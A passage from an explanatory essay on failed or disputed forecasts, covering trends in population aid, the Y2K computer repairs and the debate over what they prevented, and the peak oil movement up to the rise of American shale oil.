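| Family planning as a share of population aid | 55% | 5% (2007) | down 50 points |
| Family planning | $723 million | $501 million (2005) | down 31% |
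| Reproductive health | $237 million | $1,150 million (2005) | up 385% |
| Both categories together | $960 million | $1,651 million (2005) | up 72% |
| Family planning plus half of reproductive health, after inflation | $842 million | $718 million (2007) | down 15% |

The decline depends on the assumption that half of reproductive health money went to family planning. If the share was about two-thirds, the decline disappears. Bongaarts and Sinding had a good reason to assume a lower share, because donors were rapidly expanding other services such as emergency care in childbirth, but they had no measurement of the share. The safest conclusion is that spending on contraception stagnated or fell somewhat while the number of women who might want it grew. This was a real loss, but much smaller than a fall from 55% to 5%.

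In 2008 the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman tested whether AIDS had displaced other causes in donors' health budgets. He compared donor spending on four kinds of health aid from 1992 to 2005 and found that aid for population stagnated while the share going to HIV and AIDS rose quickly. But total aid for health and population quadrupled over those years, so donors could spend far more on AIDS without cutting everything else. Shiffman concluded that AIDS probably displaced other causes, and that the growth in total aid softened the effect. His data can't show what donors would have done without the epidemic, and some of the AIDS money came from politicians who would never have voted to spend it on contraceptives.

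### Why environmental groups dropped the subject

The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, had helped publish *The Population Bomb*, and Tanton had chaired the club's population committee in the early 1970s. In 1996 its board decided to take no position on immigration. Members who wanted lower immigration forced a vote on the matter in 1998 and lost by about 60% to 40%. Once immigration accounted for so much of American population growth, the club could hardly campaign on population without arguing about immigration.

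Climate change gave environmentalists another reason to avoid talking about population. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains why she avoided the subject for years. A dozen or so rich countries have produced most of the carbon emitted since 1990, and women in those countries were having fewer than two children each. The countries with the fastest-growing populations, such as Niger and Chad, emitted very little. Talking about their birth rates would have blamed poor people for a problem that rich people had caused. Oreskes returned to the subject in 2023 because of wildlife. People destroy habitats by clearing land, and population growth in poor countries does matter to that problem.

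Neither reason has much to do with the failure of the predicted famines to occur. An environmentalist who had never heard of Ehrlich could have reached the same conclusions from figures on immigration and carbon emissions.

### Forecast, coercion, AIDS and abortion

American spending on population programmes abroad rose from just over $100 million in 1972 to more than $500 million in 1995, an increase even after inflation. Congress then cut it by about a third in a single year. The failed forecast was therefore probably not the main cause of family planning's troubles. If it had been, donors should have lost interest around 1980, when the decade of predicted famines ended.

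That cut had much more to do with abortion, which had divided American politicians since before the forecast could fail. In 1972 a national commission under John D. Rockefeller III recommended that the United States stabilise its population and legalise abortion, and President Nixon rejected the advice on abortion. In 1984 President Reagan's government stopped funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion, even with their own money, and IPPF lost its American grant. Opponents of abortion were strong in the Republican majority that took control of Congress in 1995 and made the cut. The timing also distorts the comparisons of donor spending above, because they start from the year American funding peaked.

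The failed forecast did weaken the argument for slowing population growth. When Reagan's officials announced the 1984 policy, they also called population growth a neutral phenomenon, much as Simon had argued. Two years later a National Academy of Sciences report concluded that slower growth would help most poor countries, but less than economists had claimed in the 1950s. If the 1970s had brought famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted, neither statement would have been credible. It is harder to tell how many students of the 1980s would have followed Sinding into the field if the alarm had still been convincing.

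Coercion probably did the most of the four causes to bring about the change at Cairo, and it is the hardest to separate from the forecast, which had helped to justify it. But people objected to coercion before they knew whether the emergency was real. Rockefeller told a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974 that population programmes should become part of general development and pay more attention to the position of women. Newspapers were then reporting famine in Africa, and the forecast looked more believable than it ever would again. The campaigners who won at Cairo objected to quotas and to the way clinics treated women, and they would have done so even if the predicted famines had come.

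## Repairing the year 2000 computer problem, and the dispute over what it prevented

In the late 1990s the world spent about $300 billion repairing computers that could not tell the year 2000 from 1900. Unlike Ehrlich and the Paddocks, who could not test their famine forecast before the famines were due, programmers could test theirs by setting a computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and waiting. They found thousands of real faults, so the dispute since then has mostly been about how much harm those faults would have done and how much of the spending was necessary.

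### The fault and its repair

For decades programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. The habit went back to punched cards, which held about 80 characters each. It still made sense in 1975, when a kilobyte of memory cost $176, according to the Archives of IT, a British collection of interviews with people who worked in computing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and had never imagined that they would last more than a few years. Nearly everyone who wrote them made the same assumption, so their errors were correlated.

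A program that stores years as two digits records a birth year of 1965 as 65. In 1999 it calculates the person's age correctly, as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 65 = −65. The same fault makes a bank card that expires in 00 look a century out of date, and it moves new records to the front of a file sorted by date. Some failures occurred before 2000. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992, when she was 104, because her birth year was stored as 88 and 92 − 88 = 4.

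Some programmers also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, as 2000 is. These programmers knew that century years are usually not leap years but missed the exception, while those who assumed that every fourth year is a leap year happened to get 2000 right.

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing all the stored records and every program that read them, including programs at other companies. A cheaper method, windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. With a cut-off of 50, a program reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. In the year 2000, it would correctly calculate the age of a person born in 1965 as 35, but it would read a birth year of 1940, stored as 40, as 2040 and calculate an age of −40. Programmers therefore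 had to choose a cut-off that suited their data, and any two programs that exchanged dates had to use the same one.

Windowing also only postpones the fault. The Archives of IT cites a report that more than 80% of repairs used it, often with a window that ended in 2020. That January, parking meters in New York rejected credit cards and thousands of Polish cash registers could not print receipts.

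### Inventory, repair, testing and contingency plans

*Remediation* means finding, correcting and testing computer code that would mishandle dates in 2000 or later. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) estimated that remediation would take a large organisation two or three years and a small business perhaps six months.

The work began with an inventory, because few organisations knew what software they had. The US Social Security Administration started in 1989 and spent two years listing 30 million lines of code. It assigned 400 programmers to the repairs, and after five years they had fixed only 6 million lines. It had also overlooked 34 million lines in its branch offices. Companies had to look for chips inside machinery too, and one oil company had more than 40,000 on its offshore platforms. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K,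 once addressed 60 computing directors from a single large British group. None was confident that they could rebuild their department's key systems without introducing errors.

Organisations then decided which systems mattered most and began to repair them. By one estimate, a programmer could correct about 100,000 lines a year by hand. General Motors had 2 billion lines, which would have taken one programmer 20,000 years at that rate. Software that found and corrected dates made the job much faster. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies. These figures come from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a small body that helped governments share information, with United Nations backing and World Bank money.

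Testing took more effort than the repairs. Young (2000), who had managed such projects for nearly three years, estimates in *Reflection on Y2K* that testing took 50 to 80% of the total effort. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* says that retesting old code often took three to five times as much effort as changing it. Correcting a date was usually simple, but many old programs were so entangled that a change in one place could break something that seemed unrelated. Companies therefore had to test even the programs they had not changed, and then test again with every client and supplier that exchanged data with them. Even so, the software researcher Capers Jones estimated that every hundred repairs introduced seven new defects that testing missed.

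Since nobody could be sure of having found every fault, organisations also made contingency plans, such as doing essential work by hand and keeping extra staff on duty over the New Year. British government bodies were late with these plans as well as with testing. The National Audit Office reported that only 68% had a first plan by the target date of January 1999. By March, only 11% expected to finish testing and correcting their systems by the government's target of April. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) says that every department was ready by the New Year.

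### What the work cost

Nobody audited the total, and most of the estimates below come from market research firms and government departments. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects several of them. The figure for the United Kingdom as a whole is from Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had campaigned to make British companies take the problem seriously.

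| Who spent the money | Estimate | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | $300 billion | Gartner |
| Whole world | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| Whole world | $500 billion | a journalist at Newsweek |
| United States | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
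| United Kingdom | more than £20 billion | Guenier |
| UK central government | £380 million | UK government |
| National Health Service in England | £321 million | the health service, in 1999 |

These totals probably overstate what people spent purely to prevent failures. Many companies replaced old systems instead of repairing them, and some would have bought new ones within a few years anyway. Ian Watmore, who worked at the consulting firm Accenture, told the Archives of IT that the firm made a fortune from Y2K while doing very little Y2K work, because clients used the deadline as a reason to modernise. Some of the spending was also clearly unnecessary. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to buy new models.

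### Forecasts from recession to collapse

The best-known early warning was "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article in the trade magazine *Computerworld* by Peter de Jager, a Canadian who had noticed the fault in 1978 while working as a computer operator. Others went much further. *Time Bomb 2000*, published in 1997 by the software engineer Ed Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer, advised families on how to prepare for disruptions lasting a few days, a month, a year or ten years. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70% and compared it with the severe recession of 1973–74. The writer Gary North expected the power grid and the banks to collapse and urged readers to leave the cities.

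These predictions sounded less strange at the time than they do now. In July 1997 an internet newsgroup polled 38 computer experts, who gave the likely impact an average rating of 3.96 on a scale from one to five. A four meant banking errors, power cuts, isolated riots and a recession, with life returning to normal in two weeks to three months. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

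As the repairs progressed, some forecasters changed their minds before the deadline. De Jager published an essay called "Doomsday Avoided" in early 1999. He said in an interview with Columbia Engineering that the *Toronto Star* asked that year to photograph his survival supplies, but lost interest when he offered to show his kitchen cupboards, stocked for the usual Canadian snowstorms. From September, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions, if any. Thomas was also fairly confident by December, because failures had not multiplied as the date approached, but he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

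Companies and survivalists were therefore acting on different forecasts. A bank that repaired its accounts program expected the program to fail otherwise, and it could check this. A family that moved to the country was relying on a long series of further claims about failures spreading from one system to the next faster than anyone could repair them, which no test of a single computer could confirm.

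### What failed on and after 1 January 2000

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported failures in the United States and abroad but no serious disruption. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health programme for older people. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. In South Korea, a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and about 900 families lost their heating. In the Russian far east, a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people without heat. The committee could not confirm that the date caused every incident on its list.

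Some of the worst faults came from the repairs. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two to three hours, and then received very little data from five satellites for several days. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a column in a computing journal, attributes this to a mistaken Y2K fix.

The most harmful failure went unnoticed for months. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory program that helped estimate the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. This risk rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the program mishandled the women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Thomas reports that the error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

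The lists of failures are incomplete, because companies and governments had good reasons to keep quiet. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although news services had reported many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* (2000) quotes Senator Bennett as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems. But a bank can hide an accounting error much more easily than a country can hide a long power cut, so the unreported failures were probably mostly small.

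Individual entries also need checking. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, including the United States. The only American nuclear plant problems on the Senate committee's list are minor faults at seven plants, none in safety systems.

### The argument from those who did little

The New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false, so sceptics look at places that made few repairs. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who looks back on the dispute after 25 years in *Y2K*, belonged to a small group of sceptics whom others called Pollyannas. They agreed that critical systems needed repair in advance, but thought most organisations should treat the date fault like any other bug and correct it when it caused trouble, an approach known as *fix on failure*.

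During 1999 more and more programs had to handle dates in 2000, and Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would come before the New Year. When nothing serious happened, Quiggin and other sceptics predicted that even countries, small firms and schools that had barely prepared would be fine. The usual view was that they would not. Officials warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, embassies sent staff home, and many people expected small businesses to fail in large numbers. In Australia, 42% of small and medium-sized firms planned to do nothing about Y2K.

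The Pollyannas were right about all of these groups. Their success deserves some weight because they said in advance who would be spared, when most experts disagreed. Sceptics often add South Korea to the list of countries that did little to prepare and had few problems.

Defenders of the repairs reply that some of these countries did more than people think. International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. That is $97 per telephone line, a rough substitute for spending per computer, compared with $195 in the United States. Guenier points out that large companies in Italy and Spain worked on the problem even though their governments said little about it. This is a good answer for Italy, but not for every country. Bulgaria spent $2 per line, and Sweden spent $318.

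The International Y2K Cooperation Center attributes part of this gap to timing, because countries that started late had better tools and already knew which kinds of equipment were safe. But cheaper repairs can't explain a gap that large, because testing was the bigger expense. If testing took half the effort, even free repairs would only have cut the bill in half. The late countries must also have had less to repair, tested less or left many faults in place. The Senate committee found that most fixes abroad set computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

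Patches may explain more, because once a manufacturer corrected a product, customers all over the world could install the new version. The Conversation argues that the people who prepared in this way protected those who did not. This argument is most convincing for schools and small firms, which mostly used standard software, and less so for a bank or court with programs written for its own use, which no outside company would have corrected. Customers also had to install the patches, and some American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card software charged shoppers repeatedly for the same purchase.

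Guenier's other explanation is that poorer countries, along with Russia and eastern Europe, depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. This is plausible, though less so for South Korea. It also partly supports the sceptics' case, because much of the equipment in rich countries could keep working with the wrong date too.

Guenier compares the repairs to fire insurance. If the house doesn't burn down, people who bought insurance have not wasted their money, and people who went without were lucky. The comparison shows that companies could reasonably pay something to remove a danger they did not understand, though not how much they should have paid. A homeowner can compare the premium with records of past fires, but nobody had such records for Y2K. Guenier also concedes that people were probably less dependent on computers than they had thought.

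### What evidence could settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from comparing the losses of similar organisations that did and did not repair their systems. Researchers could also have chosen important programs at random, run unrepaired copies past midnight and worked out the damage each fault would have caused. Quiggin says almost no peer-reviewed research assessed the seriousness of the problem or the costs and benefits of different responses. Both sides therefore rely on scattered test results and reports of failures.

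The tests show that some critical systems would have stopped. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The British Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have prevented its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. When Chrysler tested the date at a Michigan assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. These examples are not a fair sample, since companies and journalists repeated the most dramatic ones. A reactor shutdown is also expensive, but it is not a meltdown. The examples are still direct evidence of what unrepaired machines would have done.

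For some systems, repair was clearly worth the money. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on Y2K, and the government estimated that a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the repairs were worthwhile if they reduced the chance of failure by more than 10 percentage points. An unrepaired program that calculates tax and interest from two-digit dates has far more than a 10% chance of going wrong.

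The evidence on chips inside machinery favours the sceptics. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail, and much of the fear about power stations and telephone networks was based on such figures. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had lowered the expected rate to 0.001%. A British government report put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. If each counts as one chip, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. Chips that failed a test often just recorded the wrong date. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, of which about three had a fault.

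The failures of January 2000 also suggest that many organisations could cope without repairing their systems in advance. The Senate committee's list includes faults in the finance, personnel and production systems of more than 15% of France's small businesses. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and one in Bari erased its records for 1999. People worked around these faults or corrected them afterwards.

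But a small firm can write its invoices by hand for a week only if its bank, telephone company and main suppliers are still working. In January 2000 they were, because they had repaired their systems. Fix on failure worked for the small firms that did nothing when large organisations had prepared, but their experience doesn't show what would have happened if the large organisations had waited too.

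A leap-year fault in 1996 illustrates the difference between an isolated failure and many simultaneous ones. On 31 December, the 366th day of the year, control software shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. Engineers at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand. They could do this because the other plant had failed first and the rest of the world was working normally. If thousands of organisations had failed on the same day, they would have competed for the same few programmers.

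Y2K was therefore probably part averted disaster and part failed forecast. Without repairs, banks, tax offices and benefit agencies would very likely have spent weeks or months correcting payments, and some people would have gone without money they needed. The collapse that survivalists feared was never likely, because few chips depended on the date and engineers could run most equipment by hand. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, so he and the programmers who argue with him disagree less than it seems. He objects to the other spending, including checks on microwave ovens at a government body where he sat on the board. No estimate divides the $300 billion between that kind of spending and the repairs that mattered.

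### What became of the forecasters and programmers

The organisations set up to deal with Y2K closed when the work was over. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. Population groups had no such end point, and Zero Population Growth had looked for new purposes after American families became smaller.

Most of the prominent forecasters kept their careers. The American economy grew by about 4% in 2000, and the recession that began in March 2001 had other causes, but Yardeni remained a well-known forecaster and founded his own research firm in 2007. Yourdon went on writing about software and published a book on computer security in 2002. North wrote about economics for conservative readers until he died in 2022. Thomas became a professor at Gresham College in London. Like Ehrlich, these men had other work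 that people valued, so an error about one date did not ruin them. (Thomas had much less to explain, since he had expected the repairs to succeed.)

De Jager became a speaker on how organisations handle change. He is still angry that people called those who did the work "fear mongers, charlatans, and scam artists", and he told Columbia Engineering that nobody has looked at Y2K honestly. He has some reason to complain, since he withdrew his warning when the evidence changed, yet many people remember only the 1993 headline.

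The programmers fared worse in some ways. Young describes employees who were doing their normal jobs one day and working on Y2K the next, often with long overtime. Retired specialists in COBOL, an old programming language for business, came back for high pay, but younger staff were practising skills that would soon be out of date. In mid-2000 the researcher Howard Rubin surveyed professionals who had been heavily involved. Seventy percent were dissatisfied with their rewards, and only 2% thought they had received more than they expected. Many said the promised bonuses, retraining and new positions never came. Rubin added that many had missed the boom in internet business while working on old code.

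Companies had also bought so many new systems before the deadline that orders fell afterwards. Susan Cuff, who worked in the British industry, remembers a small recession from 2001 to 2003. Internet shares began to collapse in March 2000, so it is hard to tell how much of the slump came from the end of Y2K work. Programmers who lost their jobs still had a general skill to offer employers, so none of them needed to keep believing in the date fault to earn a living.

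India's software industry gained the most. Western companies needed large numbers of people to read through old code, and Indian firms could supply them cheaply. In December 1998 a vice-president of Satyam Computer Services, based in Hyderabad, called Y2K "a godsend". Labour contractors also profited from the workers, charging people who wanted programming jobs abroad up to 250,000 rupees, about £3,500 at the time. India's software exports kept growing after the repairs ended, from about $4 billion in the year to March 2000 to around $6 billion the next year. Y2K had introduced many Western companies to Indian suppliers, and some later gave them other work. But exports had already been growing quickly for years, so Y2K explains only part of the growth.

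### The belief that it was a hoax

Many people quickly decided that the danger had never existed. The presenter of History Fix's *Y2K with Peter de Jager* was 11 at the time and concluded on 1 January 2000 that Y2K was a hoax. Thomas gave his lecture in 2017 partly to answer the belief that greedy consultants had invented the problem. The belief contains some truth, because some suppliers did exaggerate to sell equipment, as Thomas acknowledges. It probably spread because few people had ever seen a faulty program themselves and knew of the problem mainly from headlines about falling aircraft.

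The repairs did not earn governments much lasting trust either. The British government called its preparations an outstanding success and had evidence for this, but it was judging its own work. A quarter of a century later, Quiggin thinks hardly anyone has changed their mind.

The Conversation reports that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts are not to be trusted. On the podcast You're Wrong About, a presenter says that people now mention Y2K only when they are arguing about something else. Some call it a hoax, while others call it proof that the world can solve a problem by acting together. Opponents of climate scientists use both Y2K and Ehrlich's bet on metals against them, though climate scientists had no part in either. It is unknown how many people Y2K has persuaded to ignore a later warning. Someone who already doubts climate science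 may just find it a convenient example.

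## Peak oil activism and the rise of shale oil

The Earth holds a limited amount of oil, so production has to peak some day. In the 2000s a movement formed around the belief that *peak oil*, the start of a lasting decline in world production, was at most a few years away and that industrial society might not survive it. Its members couldn't test this prediction in advance the way programmers had tested for Y2K faults, but they could check it against new production figures every month.

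There had been similar alarms before. The Fiscal Times' *The Death of Peak Oil*, by the Reuters analyst John Kemp, quotes a 1919 report for the US Bureau of Mines in which the geologist Carl Beal warned that the country was nearing the limit of its oil production. Less than a decade later, American wells were producing more oil than people wanted to buy. The activists of the 2000s thought they had something better than Beal's judgment, an equation that had already worked once.

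### Hubbert's curve

The equation describes a curve named after M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. Let Q be all the oil produced so far and U all the oil that anyone will ever recover. Then

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/U)

where dQ/dt is production per year and k is a growth rate. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows by a fraction k each year. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero, because the remaining oil is harder to find and extract. Production is zero at Q = 0 and again at Q = U. Between those points it forms a symmetrical hump, so it is highest when Q = U/2, where it equals kU/4. Output therefore peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone.

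Solving the equation gives T, the number of years left until the peak:

T = (1/k) × ln(U/Q − 1)

For example, suppose k is 0.05 and the world had used 850 billion barrels by 2000. If U is 2,000 billion, then U/Q − 1 is 1.353, its natural logarithm is 0.302, and T is 0.302 / 0.05, or about 6 years. A larger U gives a later peak.

| All the oil anyone will ever recover (U) | Years from 2000 to the peak | Peak year | Output at the peak, barrels a day |
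|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 billion barrels | 6.0 | 2006 | 68 million |
| 3,000 billion barrels | 18.6 | 2019 | 103 million |
| 4,000 billion barrels | 26.2 | 2026 | 137 million |

The second row has a trillion more barrels than the first, which is more than the world had used by 2000, yet its peak comes less than 13 years later. Peak oil writers therefore had some reason to give little weight to news of large discoveries. But the difference between a peak in 2006 and one in 2019 mattered a great deal to someone deciding in 2005 whether to leave a career or buy farmland.

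U has to be estimated, because it depends on prices and technique as well as on the fixed amount of oil underground. Companies leave a large part of the oil in most fields behind, so a higher price or a better drill can raise U even if nobody finds a new field. People also use less oil when it is expensive, which lowers k and delays the peak further. The equation treats U and k as constants, so it gives a reliable date only if prices and techniques stay roughly as they were.

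### The American peak of 1970

Hubbert (1956) applied this kind of reasoning to the United States in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, a paper for a meeting of oil producers in San Antonio, Texas. He took 150 billion barrels as the most likely value of U, which put the peak at about 1965. He then considered the effect of adding 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas. Crash Watcher's *Refining Peak Oil Rosy Scenario Part 2* (2010) quotes his conclusion that this would delay the peak "only until about 1970". According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, he chose the extra 50 billion arbitrarily.

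American production did peak in 1970, so the forecast that made Hubbert famous was his second choice. It also underestimated output in the peak year. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* reports that he expected 3 billion barrels, while companies produced 3.5 billion.

Even so, he did far better than his critics. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival estimates from the early 1960s, when experts at the US Geological Survey considered even 590 billion barrels conservative. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives his curves a 6% growth rate. At that rate, and with 100 billion barrels extracted by 1970, a U of 590 billion would have put the peak in the mid-1990s.

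American output kept falling until 1976, although the world oil price had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Price controls kept American producers from receiving some of the increase, but believers could reasonably conclude that high prices don't always bring more oil. Hubbert's forecast for the world was less successful. In 1974 he predicted that world production would peak in 1995 if current trends continued, but it was still rising that year.

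### The warnings of 1998 and 2005

Oil industry veterans Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived the idea in March 1998, when oil was unusually cheap. In a *Scientific American* article called "The End of Cheap Oil", they estimated that the world had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and would recover only about 1,000 billion more. Conventional oil flows from ordinary wells, so their total left out tar sands and other sources that need special treatment. They expected conventional production to begin declining within about ten years.

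In 2005 Robert Hirsch, an energy analyst, led a report for the US Department of Energy that focused on how long it would take to prepare for peak oil. Cars, lorries and aircraft last for many years, so replacing them is slow, and plants that make liquid fuel from coal also take a long time to build. Hirsch concluded that a crash programme might avoid shortages if it began 20 years before the peak. Starting ten years before would leave about a decade of shortage, and waiting until the peak would leave more than 20 years.

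Hirsch's table of forecasts included Shell, which expected a peak in 2025 or later, and the consultant Michael Lynch, who saw no peak in sight, although Kemp writes that all the experts in the table expected one between 2007 and 2016. Officials who read the report therefore faced a disagreement among experts. Hirsch's argument for preparing early still holds, because a country that needs 20 years to adapt can't wait until everyone agrees on the date. But it doesn't show how much to spend on preparing, and neither does Guenier's comparison of the Y2K repairs to insurance.

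### Conferences, websites and town plans

Campbell gave a paper on oil depletion at a conference in 2001 and then founded the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), which brought together scientists and others who wanted to work out when oil production would peak and what would follow. Steve Andrews, an engineer and energy consultant in Denver, started an American branch, ASPO-USA, in 2005. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Oil?* (2007) describes ASPO-USA as a group of volunteers who had raised about $160,000, mostly from conference fees and gifts of $250 or less. Its weekly bulletin had about 3,000 subscribers, and more than 500 people came to its 2006 conference in Boston. The group expected world oil production to peak by 2015.

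Andrews told the Chronicle that ASPO-USA would close if people accepted the idea of peak oil, agreed on a reasonable date and began to respond more intelligently. He mentioned no evidence that would convince the group it had been wrong and should close. He conceded that Hubbert's missed date of 1995 had given the cause a "boy who cried wolf" stigma, but added that eventually the wolf shows up. Meadows had drawn the same moral, but people can use that moral to excuse any number of missed dates.

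The Oil Drum, a website that also began in 2005, became the main place where volunteers published technical articles and argued about production data. The Post Carbon Institute in California gave a platform to Richard Heinberg, whose book *The Party's Over* introduced many readers to the subject. Transition Towns started in England in 2006 and encouraged residents to plan for living with less oil, for example by growing more food nearby. In Congress, Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican, gave an hour-long presentation on peak oil in 2005 and formed a caucus on it with Tom Udall, a Democrat.

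These groups had far less money than the foundations that paid for population programmes or the companies that repaired their own computers. Peak oil believers mostly staked their own savings, homes and working lives.

### What believers changed in their lives

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of American culture, began studying peak oil activists in 2011. His book *Peak Oil* (2015) combined surveys with interviews and his own observations at an ASPO conference. He recruited survey respondents through two blogs. One was by James Howard Kunstler, who wrote *The Long Emergency*, a bestseller about life after cheap oil. The other was by Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who specialised in people's distress about peak oil.

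Between 75 and 80% of the respondents were men, about 90% were white, and they were typically educated and middle-aged. More than half called themselves liberal (29%) or very liberal (27%), and only 7% called themselves conservative. They believed that oil scarcity would soon cause industrial society to collapse. Schneider-Mayerson estimated very roughly that the movement had hundreds of thousands of American followers between 2004 and 2011, most of whom knew each other only online. *Peak Oil* (2017), Frank Kaminski's review of the book for Resilience, reports what they had done to prepare.

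| Preparation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | nearly 75% |
| Drove less | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
| Changed occupation | about 20% |
| Did nothing | 11% |

The share of the whole movement that changed occupation over the forecast was probably lower than one in five. Readers of these two blogs were likely to be more frightened than most, and people who had lost interest when oil prices collapsed in late 2008 were less likely to see the surveys. GOOD's *Lifestyles of the Relatively Conscientious* describes an earlier poll of 2,005 members of two environmental mailing lists, in which difficult or expensive changes came at the bottom of the list. Schneider-Mayerson's respondents fit that pattern, since far more of them had bought supplies than had changed jobs.

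Many of the preparations did no lasting harm. Driving less saves money whether or not oil is about to run short, and some respondents got into better physical shape. Buying land or leaving a profession is harder to undo. No known study has followed these people since, so nobody knows how many regretted those choices. At the time, friends and relatives called respondents "kooks" and "crackpots", and many respondents stopped mentioning their views to anyone they knew.

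Schneider-Mayerson was troubled that people with such left-wing opinions prepared privately and did little to organise. He blamed an individualistic American culture, the internet and disaster films. Kaminski replies that believers expected national governments to fail in the crisis, so they had little reason to lobby them. In Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson*, a member of the movement since 2000 objects that San Francisco, Portland and Oakland all had peak oil task forces. But the reviewer insists that there is no solution, and recalls that most people who came to the Oakland meetings never returned. Zero Population Growth could ask newcomers to have no more than two children, but a group that thinks collapse is inevitable has much less to offer someone who wants to prevent it.

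### The price spike and shale oil

In July 2008 the price of oil passed $147 a barrel, and the forecast seemed to be coming true. According to Kemp, the phrase "peak oil" was about 65 times more common in print that year than in 2000. But by the end of the year, during a financial crisis, oil cost less than $40. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker and one of the movement's best-known speakers, had bet a New York Times columnist $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 in 2010, much as Ehrlich had bet Simon on metals. The average was about $80, and Simmons's estate paid.

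When prices recovered, American companies used the money to drill for oil in shale and other tight rocks, whose pores connect so poorly that oil barely flows into an ordinary well. They drilled horizontal wells, which run a long way sideways through the rock layer, and then used hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure to open cracks through which the oil can escape.

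Both methods were old. Companies had drilled at an angle since the 1920s and had first fractured an oil well in 1947. Mitchell Energy combined the two to extract gas from Texas shale in the late 1990s, and shale gas output was already climbing quickly when Hirsch wrote his report. Kemp blames forecasters for failing to see the method's potential. That criticism is easier to make in hindsight, because oil flows through tight rock much less readily than gas does, and few people in 2005 expected the method to work as well for oil.

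Daily Energy Insider's *US monthly crude oil production reaches highest level since 1970* reports that tight rock supplied 7% of American oil in November 2008 and 51% in November 2017. Annual production had peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *U.S. crude oil production expected to increase through end of 2017* (2017). It passed that level in 2018, reaching 10.96 million, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019). Production set another record of 13.7 million in 2025. Americans have now extracted well over the 200 billion barrels that Hubbert had considered an optimistic total.

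Believers had good reasons to doubt that shale would last. Randy Udall, a co-founder of ASPO-USA, pointed out that a shale well can lose 80% of its production within two years. He was correct, but companies kept drilling new wells and got better at it. EnergyWire's *Has 'peak oil' gone the way of the Flat Earth Society?* (2013) reported that Art Berman, then ASPO-USA's director, thought operators needed about $80 a barrel to break even. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) cites a survey of oil executives that put the figure at $63 to $69 in the two largest shale basins of Texas and New Mexico, even though consumer prices had risen by roughly 40% since 2013. The economist James Hamilton had asked EnergyWire what would happen if oil dropped to $60. It dropped to $30 in February 2016. American output dipped that year and then rose to its 2018 record.

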